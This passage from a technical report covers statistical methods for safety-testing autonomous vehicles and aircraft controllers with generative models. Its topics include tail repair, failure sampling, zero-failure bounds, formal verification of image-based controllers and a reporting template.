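Heavy-tailed noise did not improve the recovery of rare classes either. The researchers trained generators on photographs in which the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest, and measured how much of the rare classes' share each generator recovered. An ordinary Gaussian diffusion model recovered 56.3%, while the heavy-tailed models DLPM and t-EDM recovered 11.3% and 5.6%. All of these generators were weak. Even in the one with the most accurate class frequencies, over half of the images would have had to change class to match the real frequencies. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, these results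 give testers no reason to expect heavier noise to restore rare cases.

A team whose model produces the right number of extreme cases should copy this control by checking whether an untrained network produces the same number. The team should then look at the cases themselves.

### Radial Tail Repair

In October 2026 the same researchers proposed correcting the tail after training. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Radial Tail Repair*, treat each case as a point with a distance from the origin (its radius) and a direction. For many heavy-tailed distributions, radius and direction become independent far from the origin, and the radius approaches a Pareto distribution, in which the share of cases beyond r falls as a power of r. The method then works as follows:

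1. **Detect.** Take 5,000 real and 5,000 generated cases. Try 30 thresholds, leaving between 6% and 30% of the cases beyond them, and test at each one whether radius and direction are independent. Find where independence begins in each set and use the larger threshold, u.
2. **Model.** For each set, record the share π of cases beyond u and fit the exponent α = 1 / (average of ln(r/u) over those cases). The fitted share beyond a radius r is π(r/u)^(−α).
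3. **Repair.** Move each generated case beyond u outwards along its own direction, until its new radius is as rare in the real data as its old radius was among the generated cases. The correction phases in between u and 1.25u, and it never moves a case inwards.

With subscripts P for real and Q for generated, the full correction is

new radius = u × (π_P/π_Q)^(1/α_P) × (r/u)^(α_Q/α_P).

For example, suppose u is 10, 10% of both the real and generated cases lie beyond it, and α is 2 for the real cases and 4 for the generated ones. Then 0.625% of real cases lie beyond a radius of 40, but only 0.039% of generated ones do, a sixteenth of the real share. The repair moves a generated case at radius 20 to 10 × 2² = 40. Since 0.625% of generated cases lay beyond 20 before the repair, 0.625% now lie beyond 40, which matches the real cases.

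On the artificial data, ordinary diffusion models were reasonably accurate for events with a probability down to about 1 in 10,000, but increasingly underweighted rarer ones. The repair recovered much of the missing probability. It also improved the precipitation tails, although the data only allowed a check down to a probability of 1 in 1,000. On the wildfire data, it sometimes overcorrected and made huge fires too common. The final benchmark was a single trial, so it is unknown how much these results vary.

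The method needs no retraining and only a few real cases, but it doesn't change the directions the generator learned. If the generator puts its heaviest rain over the wrong cities, the method makes that rain heavier without moving it. It also cannot add a missing mode, and it doesn't reduce a tail that has too much probability, such as the one Subedi and colleagues measured.

The method suits unbounded measurements such as rainfall or the size of a loss, but it has few obvious uses in driving tests. Multiplying the pixel values of a photograph doesn't produce a more extreme scene. Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake, so a Pareto tail would eventually produce physically impossible braking.

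### Supplying the missing cases

If a generator has dropped a mode that somebody can name, the direct remedy is to obtain examples of it. Waiting for them is slow, since 100 records of the bicycle mode would take about a million independent recordings. A team can instead have someone push a bicycle across a test track at night, or build the scene in a conventional simulator. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *SPHINX* that collecting rare events on real roads at scale is costly and unsafe, which is a good reason to construct the dangerous ones.

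Running the agent directly on these cases is usually the better first step, but retraining the generator on them makes sense if the team wants many variations. Either way, staged cases don't show how often such events happen naturally, so the team has to estimate that from road records. Like the altered actions used in CureWM, they also cover only what somebody thought of.

### Searching disturbances with a stated probability

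Testers can also search without the generator, by varying the quantities that define a scenario, such as positions, speeds and sensor errors. Hagg and colleagues found more variety this way than by searching a latent space. If testers specify a probability distribution for those quantities, they can distinguish likely failures from very unlikely ones.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, built a method on this idea. Let p(x) be the stated probability density of a sequence of disturbances x, for instance the errors in a sensor at each moment. They want to draw disturbances from

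p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) if x makes the system fail, and 0 otherwise.

They use a diffusion model for this, but train it on simulated disturbances instead of recorded data:

1. Draw disturbances from p(x), simulate them, and record how close each came to a failure.
2. Set a threshold that the worst half of them reach (the worst 30% in the aircraft task).
3. Train the diffusion model to produce disturbances for a requested closeness to failure.
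4. Request disturbances between the current threshold and outright failure, simulate them, and add them to the data.
5. Tighten the threshold, retrain on the cases that meet the previous one, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

The five tasks were a two-dimensional toy problem, a balancing pendulum, a car at a junction, a lunar lander, and an F-16 fighter with an automatic system that avoids hitting the ground. The F-16 task has 1,200 dimensions because the method disturbs six sensor readings at each of 200 moments. To judge the results, Delecki and colleagues used plain random sampling to collect 1,000 true failures for each task. For the lander, which fails about once in 1.8 million landings, this took two billion simulations, compared with 100,000 for the learned search.

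The table compares it with two older methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to cause likely failures, and the cross-entropy method repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the worst cases found so far. Coverage is measured against the 1,000 true failures.

| Task | Method | Samples that cause a failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion-based failure sampling | 66.7% | 87.6% |
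| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | – |
| F-16 | Diffusion-based failure sampling | 68.7% | 98.1% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42.4% | 34.1% |

These results are strong, but they don't show that the method finds rare kinds of failure. Outside the toy problem, Delecki and colleagues could identify separate kinds of disturbance only for the pendulum, which falls left or right, and the lander, which drifts one way or the other. A failure type that makes up 1 in 10,000 failures would probably be missing from the 1,000 reference cases, so the coverage score wouldn't fall if the method missed it.

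A search over explicit disturbances is also limited to the cases those disturbances can produce. Changing the error in a sensor reading, for example, cannot put a pedestrian with a bicycle on the road. If the tester's list of parameters has no entry for what a pedestrian is pushing, the search will miss the bicycle, just as a generator that dropped it would. The stated probabilities of the disturbances may also be wrong, especially far from the average, where measurements are scarce.

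### Proposals from a normalising flow

Kruse and colleagues combine a simulator with importance weighting. They train a normalising flow on the outcomes of many simulations, map known failure regions into its latent space, and fit a proposal distribution there, which deliberately draws failures more often than they occur. A flow suits this purpose because it gives an exact density for every case, which makes the weights easy to compute. The table compares the cross-entropy method in the flow's latent space with the same method applied directly to the outcomes.

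| Task | Failure rate | Error, latent space | Error, direct | Coverage, latent space | Coverage, direct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | +46% | −92% | 79% | 49% |
| Racing car in a corner | 0.62% | −4% | −96% | 81% | 58% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.43% | −61% | −100% | 58% | 4% |

The latent space helps, but with an error of −61%, a team would report a failure rate of 0.17% when the true rate is 0.43%. An estimate can therefore be much too low even when the search finds many failures.

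Like any other generator, the flow can assign failures the wrong probability. Kruse and colleagues trained the F-16 flow on a million simulations, which would include about 4,300 failures at a failure rate of 0.43%. They used some of the training cases to mark out the failure regions. Their method estimates the probability of failures the team already knows about and isn't designed to discover new ones.

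### When the search settles on one kind of failure

As in latent searches, a high failure count can hide a lack of variety. On the lander, adaptive stress testing caused a failure in 91% of its samples but covered only 3% of the true failures.

A learned search tends to do this because it trains on its own successes. Suppose two kinds of failure are equally common in a search's first samples, but the easier kind is twice as likely to be selected in each round. After ten rounds, the easier kind outnumbers the other 1,024 to 1. Delecki and colleagues keep samples from earlier rounds in the training data, which may slow this process.

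Do and colleagues argue that the problem is scoring scenes only by their outcome. Two scenes that end in a crash can get the same score even if the agent noticed the other car too late in one and steered erratically in the other. Once a search has found the first weakness, nothing in the score directs it to the second. The search can drift towards the failures that are easiest to produce, including ones that exploit a loophole in the simulator. The score also becomes uninformative when nearly every scene causes a crash, or nearly none does.

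The SPHINX system examines the driving agent before proposing new scenes. For each moment of a drive, it estimates which parts of the image influenced the agent, how much of that influence came from irrelevant areas such as the sky, how uncertain the agent's decision was, and how abruptly its controls changed. A vision-language model turns these measurements into a diagnosis, and a language model changes the scenario to test that diagnosis.

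The argument about scores is convincing, and the lander and F-16 figures support the claim about collapse. The remedy has its own weakness, because a language model selects the new scenes and may select familiar ones too often. A team can use just the less demanding half of the idea and sort failures by their apparent cause before deciding where to search next.

### The realism objection

Many engineers would object that searching outside the generator gives up the realism that was the reason for using one. A search over raw parameters can produce pedestrians who move unlike any human and cars that brake harder than their tyres allow. Reviewing these cases takes time, and an agent retrained on them might get worse at ordinary driving. Rempe and colleagues' comparison gives the objection some support, since direct adjustment produced harsher accelerations than their latent search did.

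The objection is a good reason not to report the raw number of such failures as a failure rate, but a weaker reason not to search. Testers can judge plausibility afterwards, using physical limits, the stated probabilities and human reviewers. At two minutes each, one person can review 200 failures in under seven hours. Testers shouldn't use the generator's own density to judge plausibility, because a generator that has dropped the bicycle mode would score every bicycle as implausible.

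Even if the cases come from the generator, someone has to check them, because minority guidance and unrestricted latent searches both produce impossible cases.

A team that can afford it should run both searches with comparable budgets and compare the kinds of failure:

- If both find a failure, it is probably worth fixing at once.
- If only the generator's search finds it, the list of explicit parameters may lack something important, which the team can add.
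- If only the explicit search finds it, reviewers should decide whether it could happen. If it could, the team should try to reconstruct the case with the generator, to tell whether the latent search missed it or the generator has dropped it.

This comparison does not detect failures that both searches miss, and the searches may miss the same failures if the same people chose the training data and the parameters.

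### Choosing a remedy

The real frequency, generated frequency and reconstruction result for each rare case should tell a team which row of this table applies.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator underweights a mode that the team can name | Prompt for it or oversample it, then weight the results if estimating a failure rate | Low, once the team has counted the mode in real and generated data | The real frequency may be uncertain, and the generated scenes may be near-copies |
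| The team suspects underweighting but can't name the modes | Minority guidance | Slower generation and more human checks | Implausible cases, and no help with dropped modes |
| A GAN produces the mode but many outputs are malformed | Latent resampling | A good discriminator and many steps per case | No recovery of dropped modes |
| Extremes of an unbounded, heavy-tailed quantity are too mild | Radial Tail Repair | About 5,000 real cases, with no retraining | Wrong directions stay wrong, and the repair can overcorrect |
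| The generator has dropped a mode that the team can name | Stage or construct examples and run the agent on them | Test-track time or simulator work | Natural frequency must come from elsewhere |
| The team fears failures that nobody has named | Search explicit parameters or disturbances with stated probabilities | Often tens of thousands of simulations, plus review | Anything the parameters cannot describe |
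| A learned search keeps returning one kind of failure | Restart it from varied cases, sort failures by cause, and reserve some of the budget for random sampling | More simulations | Rare kinds that no run happens to reach |

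## Reporting a search that found no failure

A search may still find no failures after a team has repaired its generator. If the team drew its test cases independently at random, it can use that result to set an upper limit on how often the agent fails in generated cases. A limit for the real world requires more evidence because it must account for cases that the generator produces too rarely or not at all.

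### The rule of three

If the agent fails in a share μ of generated cases, the chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − μ)^n. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of μ that makes this chance 5%:

μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a search finds no failures in n independently generated cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate for such cases is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 generated cases without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 100,000. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

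The same problem arises in medicine when no patient has yet had a particular complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that the simple calculation assumes every run has the same chance of failure, and that developers may already have tuned the system to pass. A team can satisfy that assumption by keeping the agent and the generator's settings fixed and drawing every case afresh. Tuning is harder to rule out. If developers fix the agent after each failure and rerun the same cases, it will probably pass them all eventually, however it behaves on other cases. Even with fresh cases, the number of attempts matters. If 20 versions of an agent each fail on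 average in 3 of every 100,000 cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a fresh set of 100,000 without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the simulator shows every failure. If a learned simulator shows only 20% of them, the limit rises fivefold, to 15 in 100,000.

### When an optimiser finds nothing

The rule of three doesn't apply to optimisation, because an optimiser uses earlier results to choose each case instead of drawing it from the generator's distribution. If the agent fails in 1% of generated cases, all of them in low sun, but the score leads the optimiser towards night scenes, it could run 100,000 simulations without a failure. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, which is more than 300 times too low.

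Independent restarts support a narrower claim. If 30 runs from fresh random starts all find no failure, then with 95% confidence, the chance that another such run would find one is at most about 10%. This figure limits only the search's success rate, and a badly designed search would also find nothing in 30 runs. A team can check for bad design by running the same search on an older version of the agent with a known weakness and counting how many runs find it.

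### From generated cases to real ones

In the running example, pedestrians pushing bicycles at night cause 5 failures per 100,000 real cases. If the generator leaves out these cases, the agent may well pass all 100,000 generated cases. A team that used the rule of three to estimate the real-world failure rate would then report an upper limit of 3 per 100,000, when the actual rate is at least 5 per 100,000.

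To correct the limit, let p(x) and q(x) be the real and generated probabilities of a case x, and let R be the largest value of p(x)/q(x) among the cases that the generator can produce. Failures inside the generator's support are at most R times as common in reality as in the generated cases. Outside the support, the agent might fail every time. Therefore

real failure rate ≤ R × (failure rate under the generator) + missing mass,

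where the missing mass is the real-world probability of all cases outside the support.

This example uses the invented scene frequencies from the start of the report, except that the generator now drops the bicycle mode completely. Among the scenes it still produces, it most underweights ordinary pedestrians crossing at night, who appear in 4,880 real scenes per million and 2,999 generated ones, so R is about 1.63. Bicycles and large animals, which the generator never produces, account for 12 of every 100,000 real cases. The corrected limit is 1.63 × 3 + 12, or about 17 failures per 100,000.

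If the generator produced the bicycle mode a hundred times too rarely instead of dropping it, R would be 100 and the limit would rise to 302 per 100,000. The team can bring the limit back to 17 per 100,000 by treating the bicycle mode as missing. It may treat any set of cases as missing, as long as it chooses the set before seeing the test results.

Testing the mode separately lowers the limit further. If the agent passes 1,000 independent and realistic bicycle scenes, its failure rate in them is at most about 3 in 1,000, so the mode adds at most 0.03 failures per 100,000 to the limit instead of 10. The agent in the running example would fail about half of those scenes, so the team would have found the problem.

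The ratio R is usually the weakest part of the calculation. It has to hold for every case, whereas 1.63 is an average over all pedestrians crossing at night. The generator may hardly ever produce some kind of pedestrian within that group. Some generators, such as normalising flows, give q(x) exactly, but nobody knows p(x) for photographs of streets. Most teams can therefore only assume a value for R, and they should report it as an assumption.

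### How much could be missing

A team rarely knows the missing mass, but it can estimate an upper limit by checking whether held-out real records lie inside the generator's support. If 10,000 independent records all do, the rule of three puts the missing mass at no more than about 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000, with 95% confidence. The generator could still be missing the whole bicycle mode, which makes up 10 cases per 100,000.

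The limit on generated failures and the limit on missing mass each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the team can be only 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident in both, the team can calculate each at 97.5% confidence, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7. The table compares the results, in failures per 100,000 real cases.

| What the team relies on | From covered cases | From missing mass | Total limit | Joint confidence |
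|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A faithful generator (false in this example) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Known frequencies, with R = 1.63 | 4.9 | 12 | 17 | 95% |
| 10,000 held-out records inside the support, with R = 1.63 | 4.9 | 30 | 35 | 90% |
| The same records, with stricter limits | 6.0 | 37 | 43 | 95% |

The last two rows require independent records and a valid test of whether each record is inside the support. Recall and coverage scores can't provide that test.

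It is often better to run the agent itself on the 10,000 held-out records. If it passes them all, the rule of three limits its real failure rate to 30 per 100,000, without a generator, a value for R or a test of the support. This limit is never higher than the corrected limit from the same records, which adds the generator's term to the same 30. A team that can run this test would use the generator mainly to find failures. The corrected limit becomes worthwhile when the team has far more records than it can run the agent on, for example because a recording can't react to what the agent does.

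### A proof for taxiing aircraft

Formal verification can remove the first term of the corrected limit. If a proof shows that the agent passes every case the generator can produce, the failure rate under the generator is zero. Underweighting then does no harm, and only the missing mass remains in the limit.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, obtained such a proof for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The network receives a view from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. It estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The verification went as follows:

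1. The researchers collected 10,000 views in a flight simulator, at random positions and headings on a 200-metre stretch of one runway.
2. They trained a GAN to produce a view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent numbers. The latent numbers stand for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.
3. They trained a smaller network to replace the GAN, because verification tools couldn't handle the original.
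4. They joined this small generator to the controller, which gave a single network that turns four numbers into a steering decision.
5. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any permitted latent code could cause.
6. They traced every cell that the aircraft could reach next. A starting cell was safe if none of these paths left the runway.

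The proof covers any starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft's initial heading is within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it also settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

These guarantees hold only for images the small generator can produce. It learned from simulated views of 200 metres of runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

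#### How the researchers caught a collapsed generator

Katz and colleagues trained two candidates for the small generator. One learned by trying to fool the GAN's discriminator, and the other mainly by copying the GAN's images. The first had collapsed and seemed to produce only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out views in which a dash is visible.

To compare the candidates, the researchers used a solver to find, for each training image, the closest image each candidate could produce. They measured closeness as the Euclidean distance between pixel values, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall was the share of training images within a chosen distance of an image the candidate could produce. The collapsed candidate did clearly worse, and its worst match lacked large sections of a dash, so they chose the other.

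On a network this small, a solver can find the best match to within a set tolerance, which the reconstruction searches that Bau and colleagues used on large GANs could not do.

The recall measure still doesn't bound the missing mass. Katz and colleagues computed it on the generator's training images, not on held-out ones. It also needs a tolerance, because a generator with four inputs can produce only a small subset of all possible 128-pixel images, and a little camera noise moves a real view outside that subset. The proof covers the nearest generated image, but the controller might steer differently on the real one. Katz and colleagues suggest adding noise to the verification as future work.

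Even a valid limit of 3 uncovered views in 10,000 would allow up to 0.5% of runs to include an uncovered view, because a 16-second run with one steering decision per second uses about 16 views.

The researchers also narrowed the range of both latent numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, after their first results showed that codes near the edge often produced images with artefacts. This truncation removed 36% of the latent codes from the proof. They report that it didn't significantly worsen recall. Anyone judging the result needs to know about the change, because some of the excluded codes may have produced realistic views.

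### Does later work close the gap?

Later researchers have made the proofs much stronger but haven't connected them to real cameras. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed several control steps together, which reduces the error that builds up from step to step. On the taxiing task, this shrank the region where the aircraft might settle from 661 cells to 240. They used the same kind of generator and write that safety with this generator "does not guarantee safety in the real world".

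ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, extended the method to a controller that steers continuously. They kept the latent range at ±0.8, so the same images were still left out. Their method also replaces the controller with simpler approximations, and for about 80% of cells the verification tools could neither confirm nor refute that the approximations were accurate enough.

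In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett completed a proof that Cai and colleagues had left unfinished. The task was to brake for a stationary obstacle, and Cai and colleagues had reached no conclusion for 3,868 of 10,000 starting cells. Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell, verifying 6,536 as safe and finding failures in 3,464. But the generator in their proof produced poor images, with a structural similarity to held-out frames of only 0.449 (1 is a perfect match).

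Akinwande and colleagues also built a better generator, in which each latent number stands for a physical condition such as lighting, so a team can report the range of lighting that a proof covers. On the taxiing task, it raised structural similarity from 0.849 to 0.904 with a network of about the same size. But that score is an average over held-out frames, so it can't show whether rare views are missing. The frames also came from simulators, and the researchers acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

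Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent code, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. On average, its images were closer to the real ones than a GAN's, and proofs became much tighter. But a generator that is given only an aircraft's sideways position and heading can't produce both a view with a centreline dash and one without it for the same state. Removing variation makes a proof easier partly by leaving cases out. The researchers say their certificates apply only to the system with the generator in it.

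A different approach avoids generating images. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, measured how wrong the perception network was during recorded runs, then verified the controller for all errors up to a statistical limit. In the simplest version of their technique, the team sorts the largest errors from N independent runs. A new run from the same conditions then exceeds the error ranked

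⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

with probability at most α. This removes the generator's blind spots, but rare cases still require a lot of data. For α = 5%, 19 runs are enough to give a limit, whereas α = 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. The runs also have to represent the conditions in which the agent will operate.

### A reporting template

The example column describes a hypothetical team that tested the agent from the running example and found no failure.

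| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Places, dates, sensors, number of independent records, and how the team separated the held-out ones | 100,000 independent records from one city, April to October, and 10,000 held-out records from other drives |
| Generator and sampling settings | Model and checkpoint, temperature, truncation, guidance, number of steps, limits on latent codes, and any changes after the first results | GAN, final checkpoint, no truncation, no changes |
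| Rare events tested | For each event, its real and generated frequencies, the reconstruction result, and the number of agent tests and failures | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night: 10 in 100,000 real records, none in 100,000 generated cases, all reconstructions failed, agent not yet tested |
| Search method and budget | Random draws or optimisation, the score, restarts, number of simulations, earlier attempts, and the simulator's known errors | 100,000 random draws in a conventional simulator, first attempt with this version, no failures |
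| Bound with assumptions | Separate limits for generated and real cases, with confidence levels. For an optimiser, write "none" | Generated cases: 3 per 100,000 at 95% confidence. Real cases: 43 per 100,000 at 95% joint confidence, assuming R = 1.63 and a valid test that all held-out records lie inside the support |
| Known omissions | Dropped modes, conditions absent from the data, and cases that nobody could judge | Pedestrians pushing bicycles at night, large animals, and all winter weather |

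The omissions belong in the summary as well as in the table, because many readers will read only the summary. This team could write: "The agent passed 100,000 randomly generated cases. The generator does not appear to produce pedestrians pushing bicycles at night, and we have not tested the agent on them."
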